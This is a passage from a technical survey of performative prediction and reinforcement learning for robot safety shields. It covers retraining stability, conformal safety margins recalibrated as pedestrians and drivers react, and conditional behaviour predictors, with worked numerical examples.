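Retraining may not converge when small changes in the model can cause large changes in behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses one half. Suppose the shield switches on a warning light whenever the model gives the worker at least a 50% chance of entering, and that workers always stay out when the light is on and always walk in when it is off. If the model forecasts entry, the light comes on and nobody enters, so the refitted model forecasts 0%. The light then goes off, everybody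 enters, and the next model forecasts 100%, so the forecasts keep alternating for ever.

No stable model exists here, because every forecast leads to data that contradict it. The optimal model forecasts exactly 50%, which keeps the light on and everyone out. This forecast must always be wrong, because an accurate forecast of 0% would switch the light off.

Shields have jumps like this by design. With a limit of 20%, a shield allows an action with an estimated risk of 19.9% and blocks one at 20.1%, so a tiny change in the model can change what the robot does in a given state. The sensitivity condition then fails for that state. The effect may be milder in a large environment, where a change in one state affects only a small part of the logs.

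Strong reactions cause trouble even without jumps. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

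### Mixing several models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid these obstacles by letting the designer draw a model at random from a set, called a mixture, for each deployment. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture's models brought about.

Their result relies on online learning, in which an algorithm picks a model each round, then sees the data and incurs a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the data, even if an opponent picks the data after seeing the model. A reacting population can do no more than such an opponent, so the guarantee still holds when each round's data come from *D*(θ). This means that, on average over the rounds, no fixed model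 would have done noticeably better on the same data, which is the definition of a stable mixture. The argument requires no assumption about how strongly or smoothly people react, and it extends to several learners at once and to reactions that depend on every model deployed so far.

Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm for convex losses, and so is refitting to the whole history (instead of the latest batch) when the loss is strongly convex. In the warning-light example, Farina and Perdomo find that refitting to the whole history makes the forecasts approach one half. If the light starts on, the next forecasts are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. They note that the resulting mixture is stable and, in the limit, optimal.

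That result is less reassuring for a shield. The light is on when the forecast is 1/2 and off when it is slightly lower, so workers walk into the robot's path every second round. Always forecasting 1/2 would keep workers out of the path with the same average squared error, 0.25.

Each deployment is also a live trial of a shield among people. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of trials. For a model with *d* parameters and a permitted gap of ε from perfect stability, its method needs about *d* × log(1/ε) deployments. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 46 deployments, against 10,000 for gradient descent on a general convex loss. Farina and Perdomo also prove that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. None of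 these guarantees limits the harm in any one trial, because they all concern the average loss.

### When the policy changes the environment

A shielded robot moves through a sequence of states, and people's reactions change which states follow. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory from forecasting to this case. Deploying a policy π produces a Markov decision process *M*(π), whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on π. This covers reactions to a robot's reputation, such as those of warehouse staff who have heard that the robots always give way.

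*V*(π′, π) is the expected total reward of policy π′ in the environment that has adapted to π. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises *V*(π, π), the reward a policy earns once the environment has adapted to it. It is performatively stable if no other policy π′ achieves a higher *V*(π′, π) while the environment stays adapted to π.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single state and two actions, which we can read as a robot waiting for a worker or going first. If the robot waits a fraction θ of the time, waiting earns 0.5 − εθ and going first earns 0.5 + εθ. We can imagine that people make more room for a robot that sometimes waits. With ε = 0.2, a robot that waits a quarter of the time earns 0.525 per step on average. But in the environment that policy creates, going first earns 0.55 and waiting only 0.45, so retraining leads to always going first. That policy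 is stable, but people stop making room and the reward falls to 0.5.

To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues penalise policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. If rewards and transitions respond smoothly to changes in the policy and the penalty is strong enough, repeated optimisation reaches a stable policy for the penalised problem. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, their proof requires a penalty strength of nearly two million, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if each step earns at most 1. A penalty of that size would leave the rewards with almost no influence on the policy.

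Much weaker penalties were enough in their simulation. A learner steered an actor across a grid, while other agents, the followers, could give up a small amount of reward to override its moves by majority vote. The followers adapted to each new policy, and one parameter set how sharply they switched to the better option. At a penalty of 1, retraining failed to converge when the followers responded very sharply. With gentler followers, it converged only if the penalty was large enough. The results for limited data also assume that the deployed policy visits the states and actions the best policy would visit often enough. A shield undermines this assumption because blocked actions never appear in the logs.

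Later work aims at the optimal policy directly. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how performance changes by trying pairs of slightly different policies, each in the environment that has adapted to it. The learner then uses these differences to choose which policy to move towards. This was the first method with a proof that it finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the environment reacts smoothly, that a penalty outweighs these reactions, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. A shield keeps the agent out of certain states, so it would usually break the last condition. The method also has to try its policy variations on real co-players.

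Several agents may be adapting at once. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study games in which one function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player gains when that player alone changes policy. Robots that all earn the same reward for the warehouse's total deliveries are an example. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that if the environment's response to the players' policies has limited sensitivity, such a game has a performatively stable equilibrium, where no player gains by changing policy alone while the environment stays as it is. When the response is weak, every such equilibrium is also close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who learn separately get near a stable equilibrium at some point, but the average of their policies over time need not be near one. Warehouse workers and robots with different aims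 may not fit this model, and agents that learn together disturb one another's training even when the environment doesn't respond to their policies.

### The survival chain

Mixtures make stability achievable for any forecasting problem with a suitable loss, but Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that they do not always do so for policies. The counterexample, which Mandal generated with the AI model Fable 5, is a chain of stages that an agent must survive.

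In the corridor example, a robot has to pass ten doorways in a row, keeping left or right at each, and earns a reward only if it gets through them all. On each trip, workers come out on only one side. The robot has a 20% chance of a collision at each doorway where it keeps to that side, and the other side is safe. The workers adapt to the robot's policy by coming out on whichever side makes it more likely to fail.

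A robot that always keeps left meets workers on the left and gets through with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. The best policy tosses a fair coin at every doorway. It has a 10% chance of a collision at each doorway, whichever side the workers choose, and gets through with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. No mixture of policies does better.

Suppose the designer looks back over the logs of any mixture. Always keeping left would have succeeded on every trip where the workers were on the right and on 11% of the other trips. The figures are reversed for always keeping right. The two success rates average (100% + 11%) / 2, about 55%, however the trips were split, so at least one of these policies must look 20 points better than anything the robot did. If the designer switches to it, the workers move to the side the robot now uses, and the success rate drops to 11%.

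The designer will always find a policy in the logs that seems better, so no mixture is stable in the ordinary sense, which Mandal calls global stability. The gap comes from the length of the chain. Both figures are 90% with one doorway, but they are 81% and 82% with two, and they move further apart as more doorways follow. In forecasting, a rival model faces the same data points as the deployed one, whereas a rival policy goes through a different sequence of states. In this example, the rival policy gains by being right at every doorway on the same trip.

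Mandal also defines a weaker notion, local stability. It covers changes of action one state at a time, weighting each state by how often the deployed policies visit it and assuming that those policies continue as before afterwards. In the chain, mixtures can come arbitrarily close to local stability because left and right are about equally good on average at any single doorway. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm, which gradually raises the probability of actions that have done well in each state, reaches local stability however the environment reacts.

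If the reaction can change the transition probabilities by only a limited amount, global stability is provably achievable to within a gap of at most γε/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest total change in the probabilities for any state and action, measured from a fixed reference. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 9 on a scale where the best possible total reward is 10, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. Mandal's lower bound, which applies to learners with limited data, is about 0.011 with the same numbers. The true gap could lie anywhere between the two.

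A two-player version of the chain, in which the second player chooses which side is dangerous, matters more for shields. Mandal describes a mixture in which the robot tosses its coin at every doorway, while the other player picks one side at random for the whole trip. Although this mixture is perfectly stable locally, it is far from stable globally, because with the numbers above, always keeping left would have succeeded about 55% of the time instead of 35%. A co-player's choices can therefore leave a mixture locally stable but globally unstable, even when the rules of the game are fixed.

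### Stable shields that freeze or take too much risk

A stable behaviour model matches the data that its own shield produces. The following cases suggest that this guarantees little. They apply the definitions to the invented numbers used for the worker and the driver.

For the worker, the behaviour model is a single probability of entry, and the shield blocks the robot's advance if that probability is above 20%. A forecast of 90% makes the robot wait, and the worker then enters 90% of the time in the new logs. If the forecast is 10%, the robot advances and the entry rate is 10%, so both models are stable under retraining. They also have the same performative risk, 0.09 in squared error, so a designer who minimised that risk could still choose the model that freezes the robot. The original logs gave a forecast of 74%, which is above the threshold, so retraining moves the forecast to 90% in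 one step and keeps it there.

When the shield slowed the car, the waiting driver pulled out 60% of the time, not the 5% that the model forecast. Refitting the model to the new logs raises the forecast to 60%. The shield now calculates a risk of 6% for slowing and 12% for keeping speed, because a crash is twice as likely at full speed if the driver pulls out. Both risks are over the 0.8% limit, so the shield falls back on the less risky action, which is still to slow down. The driver again pulls out 60% of the time in the next logs, so refitting no longer changes the forecast. The 6% risk for slowing is correct, but the true risk of keeping speed is still 1%, and the logs no longer contain any cases that would show this.

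A stable model can also be accurate on average but wrong in the states that matter. Around a cautious player, the ghost turned towards Pac-Man 54% of the time on average, but 90% of the time from one step away. If the shield keeps the player just as cautious, every refit returns 54%, which is 36 points too low at one step. The shield makes those close encounters rare, so they have little effect on the average. Local stability has the same weakness, because it weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it.

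More of the same logs will not reveal any of these errors, but a few supervised trials of the blocked action might. If the robot advanced 20 times with an operator ready to stop it, the frozen model would predict that the worker enters about 18 times, but the worker would actually enter twice on average.

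## Safety margins recalibrated as others respond

Instead of retraining the forecaster, a designer can measure how far co-players usually stray from its forecast and keep the ego agent at least that far from the forecast path. This safety margin doesn't require an accurate forecast, because a poor one produces a wider margin. But the margin's size affects how the ego agent moves, which can change how far co-players stray.

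### How conformal prediction sets a margin

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past forecasting errors to set a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) built such margins into a robot's motion planner in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction*.

1. Choose a forecaster and stop changing it. It might predict that the worker will keep walking at the current velocity for the next five seconds.
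2. Record *N* encounters. Score each one by the largest distance, at any moment, between the worker's forecast position and actual position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted miss rate. That score is the margin.
4. Keep the robot away from the forecast position by the margin plus the clearance it would need from a person whose position it knew exactly.

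With 19 encounters and α = 0.1, the margin is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.6 metres and the required clearance is 0.5 metres. The robot then stays at least 1.1 metres from the worker's forecast position, which keeps it at least 0.5 metres from the worker if the forecast is off by no more than 0.6 metres.

The worker will stay within the margin with a probability of at least 90% if the next encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It falls within the margin if it is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20. This guarantee requires no other assumption about how people behave.

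A margin's coverage is the share of encounters in which the co-player stays within it. Coverage is an average, so a margin with 90% coverage can still fail in every close encounter if close encounters make up a tenth of the total.

### Why a new policy breaks the guarantee

Suppose the designer recorded the encounters while the robot had no margin. With a margin, the robot swings out earlier and wider, and a worker who used to dodge it may now walk straight on. The new encounter comes from a different process than the recorded ones, so the 20 orderings are no longer equally likely. The designer can record new encounters and recompute the margin, but the robot will then drive differently again.

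*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) named this problem endogenous distribution shift and pointed out that most earlier planners with conformal margins assumed other agents do not react. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that one such planner ignored feedback effects.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, show that coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the robot's new driving style shifts the data by 0.3 on this measure, a 90% margin might hold in only 60% of encounters. The limit doesn't determine whether coverage will fall or rise. If it rises, the robot's margin is wider than it needs to be.

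### Deploying, collecting, recalibrating and smoothing

Binny and Dixit's remedy is to repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. Their ego agent uses model predictive control, which means it plans ten steps ahead, takes the first step, and plans again. Each of the ten steps has its own margin because forecasts further ahead are less accurate.

1. Deploy the planner with the current margins, which are zero at the start.
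2. Collect 250 runs.
3. Compute new margins from those runs by conformal prediction.
4. Smooth the change by setting each margin to (1 − γ) × old margin + γ × newly computed margin. They mostly used a γ of 0.8 or 0.9.
5. Stop if the margins have changed by less than a set tolerance. Otherwise start another round.

At a fixed point, the margins match the data that the planner itself produces, which is the counterpart of performative stability for margins.

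The proof that the loop converges to a fixed point resembles the one for repeated retraining. One constant bounds how much the margins change per unit of change in the distribution of runs, measured by earth mover's distance. A second bounds how much that distribution changes per unit of change in the margins. If their product is below 1, the loop is a contraction, meaning each round brings any two starting points closer together, and it converges to a single fixed point.

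Binny and Dixit argue that the first number is at most 1 under mild assumptions. This is doubtful, because a percentile can jump when few scores lie near it. Suppose workers stray by 0.2 metres in 91% of encounters and by 1.2 metres in the other 9%, so the 90% margin is 0.2 metres. If a change in the robot's driving makes workers stray by 1.2 metres in another 2% of encounters, the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.02 metres, but the margin grows by 1 metre, 50 times as much. The second number can also be large, for example when a slightly wider margin makes the planner pass a person on the left instead of the right.

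The proof covers the loop without smoothing. Smoothing can help when the loop overshoots. Suppose that whenever the margin is 10 centimetres too wide, people's reaction makes the next calibration 15 centimetres too narrow. Without smoothing, the error alternates between too wide and too narrow and grows by half each round. With smoothing at γ = 0.5, the next margin is only 2.5 centimetres too narrow, and the errors shrink toward zero.

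### Too cautious with two agents, too optimistic with three

Binny and Dixit tested the loop in a simulation where car-like agents start on a circle and cross to goals roughly opposite. A run succeeds if the ego agent reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no agents collide. They compared four methods on 200 test runs each. For a fair comparison, one-time calibration used 1,000 runs in a single batch, and the repeated methods split 1,000 runs into four rounds of 250. One variant also retrained the forecaster in every round.

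With two agents, only the ego agent used a margin. The other relied on its forecasts alone to avoid collisions. The target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside the margin.

| Two agents | Collisions | Positions outside margin | Ego agent's deviation from its path | Other agent's deviation | Average time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 0.12 | 0.12 | 6.10 s | 57.0% |
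| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 7.64 s | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.35% | 0.32 | 0.08 | 6.67 s | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 6.83 s | 97.0% |

The margin calibrated once was much too wide, with only 0.3% of positions falling outside it when the target allowed 15%. It prevented every collision, but in 19 of the 200 runs the ego agent didn't reach its goal in time, a milder version of the freezing robot problem. With recalibration and retraining, only six runs failed, three of them through collisions. The difference between three collisions and none is too small to show that the narrower margin was less safe.

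The likely reason is that the ego agent had no margin in the calibration runs. It drove close to the other agent, which swerved and was hard to forecast. Once the ego agent kept its distance, the other agent deviated less from its own path (0.08 instead of 0.12), so a narrower margin would have been enough.

With three agents, all of them used margins, and the target was 10%.

| Three agents | Collisions | Positions outside margin | Ego agent's deviation from its path | Other agents' deviation | Average time | Success |
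|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 35.17% | – | 0.17 | 0.23 | 8.72 s | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 2.33% | 40.4% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 11.04 s | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 1.00% | 11.03% | 1.04 | 1.25 | 13.29 s | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained | 0.00% | 7.1% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 11.90 s | 97.0% |

This time the margin calibrated only once was too narrow, and 40.4% of positions fell outside it. The agents had taken fairly direct routes during calibration, but made long detours once they all had safety margins to keep. The forecaster had been trained on the old routes, which probably explains its larger errors. Since a margin calibrated only once can be too wide or too narrow, a designer can't solve the problem by always adding a little extra.

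Recalibration without retraining did less well here. It slightly missed the target, with 11.03% of positions outside the margin, and succeeded no more often than calibrating once. When Binny and Dixit ran the loop past its stopping point, the margins began to change again, so they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. They tried three values of γ, and the margins oscillated, most strongly with little smoothing. The loop cannot have been a contraction in this experiment, even though it met the stopping rule after four rounds. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that a margin has settled.

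The loop also gives no protection before it reaches the fixed point, so using it in a warehouse would put workers at risk during the early rounds. In the two-agent test without retraining, the ego agent collided in none of the first-round runs but in 6.5% of the second-round runs. In the three-agent test with retraining, the share of positions outside the margin was 71% after the first round, then 27%, 12% and 7%.

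### A correction for the next reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek a guarantee for every round. Before the robot uses a new plan, they calculate how far co-players could move in response and widen the margin by that amount. They use a single margin, called the radius, for the whole path. The co-player should stay inside the tube formed by all points within that radius of the forecast path.

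Let *r* be the current radius and *q* the radius needed for the current plan, computed by conformal prediction from the latest runs with that plan. The next radius, *r′*, must be large enough for the next plan, which has produced no data yet. Two limits make it possible to choose such a radius.

- If the radius changes by one metre, the robot's plan changes by at most *L*, measured as the largest change in its controls at any moment.
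- If the plan changes by one unit, no co-player's position changes by more than β metres at any moment.

Multiplying them gives κ = β*L*, the furthest that a co-player can move per metre of change in the radius. A change from *r* to *r′* therefore moves a co-player by at most κ|*r′* − *r*|, and its distance from the forecast path can grow by no more than that. The new radius is wide enough if

*r′* ≥ *q* + κ|*r′* − *r*|.

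The unknown *r′* appears on both sides because the size of the change determines how strongly people may react to it. If the radius is shrinking, |*r′* − *r*| equals *r* − *r′*, and if it is growing, it equals *r′* − *r*. Solving each case for the smallest *r′* gives

- *r′* = (*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ) if *q* ≤ *r*, so the radius shrinks or stays the same
- *r′* = (*q* − κ*r*) / (1 − κ) if *q* > *r*, so the radius grows.

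Suppose a robot has been driving with a radius of 2.0 metres, the new data indicate a radius of 0.8 metres, and κ = 0.25. The next radius is (0.8 + 0.25 × 2.0) / 1.25 = 1.04 metres. This is a reduction of 0.96 metres, so co-players can move by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. Without the correction, the radius would drop by 1.2 metres to 0.8 metres. Co-players could then move by 0.3 metres, so the robot might need a radius of 1.1 metres and have only 0.8.

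If the next round of data again requires 0.8 metres, the radius falls to about 0.85 metres. If it requires 1.2 metres, the radius grows to (1.2 − 0.25 × 1.04) / 0.75 ≈ 1.25 metres.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need *L*. It computes the plan for one candidate radius after another and looks for the smallest radius that satisfies the requirement. This is exact but slower, because it solves the planning problem again for each candidate.

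### Safe in every round, but not always settled

The update requires κ to be below 1. Otherwise, each metre added to the radius could move co-players by a metre or more, and a radius that is too small might never become large enough.

The proof that the radius converges needs a stricter condition, κ below 1/3. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to the stable radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). The 2 appears because the radius needed for people's behaviour can be off by κ times the distance, and the correction can add as much again. This bound is 2/3 when κ = 0.25, so the radius settles, but it is 2 when κ = 0.5, and the proof no longer rules out a radius that keeps moving. Each round is still safe, but the designer may have to keep collecting data indefinitely.

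Sampling error has a larger effect on the radius as κ approaches 1/3. If each calibration is off by at most *C*, the radius ends up within *C*/(1 − 3κ) of the stable value. With κ = 0.25, an error of 5 centimetres per round can leave the radius 20 centimetres from that value.

The guarantee for each round can also fail if the calibration sample is unlucky. To make the guarantee hold with 95% confidence, the method uses a slightly higher score than the basic rule does. With 1,000 runs and a 90% target, it uses the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st. The 5% risk applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds the proof does not guarantee that every radius was wide enough.

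### A car with a pedestrian, and a drone among drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the update in two simulations with a 90% target. In one, a car has five seconds to get as close as it can to a goal while staying at least 0.8 metres from a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at a steady half a metre per second but also moves away from the car, and does so faster when the car is closer. The team deliberately left this reaction out of the forecaster. Each round had 1,000 runs.

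With the correction and recalibration in every round, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled near 0.78 metres. Coverage stayed at the target throughout, and the car got nearer to its goal as the radius shrank. The other rules did much worse.

- Recalibrating in every round, without allowing for the next reaction, gave coverage near zero in the early rounds. It recovered once the radius stabilised.
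- Two rules relied on a single calibration, one with the correction and one without. Both had a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell to near zero and did not recover. The correction alone did not help, because the calibration data were out of date.

The early collapse in coverage may have happened because a very large radius keeps the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacts, and calibrating on that data gives a small radius. The car then drives in close, and the pedestrian reacts by leaving the forecast path. Coverage probably fell so far because the simulated pedestrians differ little from one another, so a radius that is slightly too small misses nearly all of them. With a more varied crowd, coverage would probably decline more gradually.

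Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean the car came too close. This pedestrian always moves away from the car, so a pedestrian outside the tube may be further from danger than the forecast implied.

In the other simulation, an ego drone flew among five others, with 200 calibration runs per round. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 3.8 after one round and about 1.0 after five, and the ego drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. Coverage stayed above 90%. But no rule led to a collision in the test runs, even without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to fly together with the same collision-avoiding policy, so they were already adapted to such behaviour and hardly changed course when the ego drone's radius changed. The simulation shows that the update can safely shrink a cautious margin, but not whether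 the correction prevents accidents.

The drones used κ = 0.6, which is within the safety limit but outside the range covered by the convergence proof. The radius still settled, perhaps partly because it was mostly shrinking. In rounds where the radius shrinks, the proof's error factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 for κ = 0.6, so the error still falls. The factor is 3 in rounds where the radius grows, so only those rounds could make it diverge.

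### When reactions are too strong for any margin

Mahrous and Di Pietro ask what any method could guarantee once a model has reached performative stability. Their measure of reaction strength, *L*, is an upper bound on how much the data change, in total variation, per unit of change in the model. They prove that if *L* is 1 or more, no method with a fixed amount of data can guarantee both the target coverage and an informative prediction in every such environment. An uninformative prediction includes every possible outcome, such as "the worker will either enter or stay out".

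The proof compares two environments, such as two warehouses. Whatever the model forecasts, workers enter slightly more often than that in the first warehouse and slightly less often in the second. After many refits, the forecast climbs to nearly 100% in the first and falls to nearly 0% in the second, so the correct final predictions are opposite. But in any single round the two warehouses produce almost the same data, and for any fixed number of observations, the difference can be small enough to go unnoticed.

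If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires more data by a factor of about 1/(1 − *L*)², which is 4 at *L* = 0.5 and 100 at *L* = 0.9. In a simple simulation, bringing coverage to within two percentage points of the target took about 200 samples with no reaction and about 1,300 at *L* = 0.7, according to a fitted curve.

In another simulation, applicants adjusted their data in response to a credit-scoring model. As they reacted more strongly, coverage from margins calibrated on the old data fell well below the 90% target. Repeatedly retraining the model and then recalibrating the margins kept coverage close to 90%, but the margins were wider.

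These results concern forecasts in general, and *L* is a different quantity from κ, which is measured in metres per metre. The impossibility result also describes the worst case, so a method may still work in a particular warehouse where *L* exceeds 1, but no one could guarantee this in advance.

### What the guarantees take for granted

The update by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needs a starting radius that is already safe. They suggest choosing one large enough to be safe whatever the robot does, so the first round resembles a worst-case shield. In the narrow corridor, such a radius would fill the full width, so the robot would stay outside and learn nothing about what happens when it enters.

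The limit on people's reactions, β, is harder to justify. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from how quickly a small difference in the robot's motion can grow into a large difference in a person's path, and it increases steeply with the length of the plan. For example, if the gap between two possible paths can grow by 5% per time step, the sum of these gaps in the formula is about 13 over 10 steps and 209 over 50. A limit that loose soon pushes κ above 1.

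Some reactions have no such limit. The driver waiting at the junction either pulls out or doesn't, so if a small drop in the car's speed is enough to change that decision, it moves the other car by many metres. The assumption suits people who edge aside gradually but fails for people who decide whether to go first, which is where a wrong forecast is most dangerous.

Designers could instead estimate the limit from data by trying a range of radii and measuring how much people's paths change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe this option and subtract the chance of a wrong estimate from the overall confidence. Outside a simulator, however, the robot would have to try radii not yet shown to be safe while driving among people.

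Teams of robots are an easier case than pedestrians because their software can be known, whereas nobody has a comparable description of how a pedestrian decides where to walk. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this kind of update to robot teams. In one of its simulations, six drones of two types carry a load together, and the margin covers the gap between the force each drone commands and the force it delivers. Cherenson and Panagou calculated the response limits, about 0.11 and 0.32 for the two types, from the drones' software and assumed limits on the physical errors. They then ran the same simulated missions with different margins, and every measured response stayed below the calculated limit. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins held in 99.9% of missions for the lighter drones and 96.1% for the heavier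 ones, against a target of 90%. If no allowed margin meets the requirement, the team returns to its starting margin, which must already be safe.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers another approach for when a new policy changes the data. It builds on methods that give more weight to past cases that resemble what the new policy will encounter. It replaces the response limit with an estimate of how much more or less likely the new policy makes each case, which is hard to get when a case has many variables. It too assumes a safe starting policy.

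Several other conditions make the updates hard to use outside a simulator.

- **Repetition.** Each round of the car study used 1,000 runs of the same encounter. The theory treats the runs as independent and the pedestrians' way of reacting as fixed, so it doesn't cover workers who remember yesterday's robot or change their habits over time.
- **Plans fixed in advance.** Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have the robot choose its whole sequence of movements before it starts. Even the drone, which corrected its course as it flew, steered around the others' forecast positions and ignored their real ones. Binny and Dixit's planner does respond to what it sees, but has no guarantee before the loop converges.
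- **No human reactions.** Both 2025 studies used only simulations, and their designers wrote or trained the co-players' responses. No one has shown in these experiments that a real pedestrian's reaction stays within the assumed limits.

### Shifts that the ego agent does not cause

Data about co-players can also change for reasons unrelated to the ego agent. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address changes such as heavier traffic or poorer visibility. They train a generative model to produce synthetic data for any given traffic density. While driving, the robot measures the density, generates matching data and uses them to calibrate its margin. It then widens the margin to allow for differences between the synthetic data and reality.

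This works with a single correction because the robot can observe the traffic density, and choosing a wider margin doesn't change it. The size of an endogenous shift depends on the margin, so each correction creates a need for another. A designer could try giving the generative model the robot's own policy as an input, but would then need data on how people respond to each policy.

Another family of methods, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the margin during operation in response to recent errors, whatever caused the shift. Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. A margin that held for nine hours and failed throughout the tenth would still average 90% coverage. This may be acceptable for forecasting electricity demand, but not for a robot approaching someone in a corridor.

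### A margin that counts every reaction as an error

Recalibration corrects the size of the margin, but the forecast still leaves out how others react. In the car study, much of the final 0.78-metre margin probably covers pedestrians stepping out of the car's way. This movement makes the encounter safer, yet the margin widens equally on all sides, so the car must also keep clear of the space the pedestrians have just left. A perfectly calibrated margin can therefore make a robot detour around people who would have made room for it.

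Wang et al. (2026) reduce this problem by changing both the forecast and the margin. Their predictor takes the vehicle's planned controls as an input, so the pedestrian's forecast path already includes the expected response to that plan. A robust conformal margin then has to cover only the remaining errors, including those that arise because the vehicle's final plan differs from the plans in the calibration data.

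## Predictors that take the agent's own plan as an input

Wang et al. use conditional prediction, which forecasts co-players' movements with the ego agent's future plan as an input. A shield with such a predictor can make a separate forecast for each action, such as a 10% chance that the worker steps in if the robot enters the corridor and a 90% chance if the robot waits.

### How a conditional predictor works

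*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) presents an early predictor of this kind for road traffic, using data from the self-driving company Waymo. Its neural network takes in the lanes, the traffic lights, the recent movements of everyone nearby, and one candidate path for the ego vehicle, given as a list of future positions. It outputs 287 possible paths for another vehicle over the next 15 seconds, each with a probability and an uncertainty around every position. The planner runs the network again for each candidate path. If the ego vehicle's path cuts in front of another car, the network should give more probability to the paths on which that car slows down.

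The training data are ordinary driving logs that cover about 18 years of continuous driving. For each scene, the training procedure picks a random vehicle as the ego vehicle and gives the network that vehicle's actual path. The network learns to give a high probability to the paths that the other vehicles drove. In 5% of the examples it gets no ego path, so it also learns to make ordinary forecasts.

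Comparing the two forecasts gives a measure of influence. If *P*(*y*) is the ordinary probability that the other car takes path *y*, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is its probability given ego path *x*, the measure is

*D*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) · ln( *P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*) ), summed over the paths *y*.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the ego path does not change the forecast. Suppose the other car slows down with probability 0.5 in the ordinary forecast and 0.9 if the ego vehicle changes lane. Then *D* = 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. Tolstaya and colleagues average *D* over the paths the ego vehicle might take, weighted by their probabilities, and call the result the interactivity score. The score is the same in both directions, so it does not show which of two cars influences the other.

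On more than eight million pairs of vehicles, conditioning reduced the average forecasting error by 10%. It reduced the error of the best of the six most likely paths by only 3%, so a large part of the gain came from choosing better among paths that the ordinary forecast already included. On Argoverse, a public benchmark, conditioning reduced the error of the best path by about 1%. It helped most for pairs with high interactivity scores, except those with the very highest scores, where many of the vehicles were close together and almost stationary.

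Tolstaya and colleagues also show a case that their method gets wrong. Two cars slow down side by side because a traffic light is changing. The network uses one car's braking to predict the other's, although neither car is reacting to the other. The researchers acknowledge that the model cannot separate correlation from causation.

### Observing a path and choosing it

The traffic light example illustrates a general problem. In the logs, a driver's path is partly a response to the other drivers, so a network trained on logs learns which behaviour by others tends to accompany a path, but a planner needs to know what behaviour the path would cause. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that relying on such a network makes a planner overconfident that others will yield.

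Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logs contain 1,000 encounters at a roundabout, where a driver waits to enter while another car approaches. In 500 of them, the approaching car slows early and leaves a gap, and the waiting driver enters in 450 of these. In the other 500, the approaching car does not slow early, and the waiting driver enters in only 50. In those last 50, the approaching car brakes late in 20 and does not give way in 30.

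Drivers entered 500 times, and the other car gave way in 470 of these cases:

*P*(gives way | enters) = 470 / 500 = 94%.

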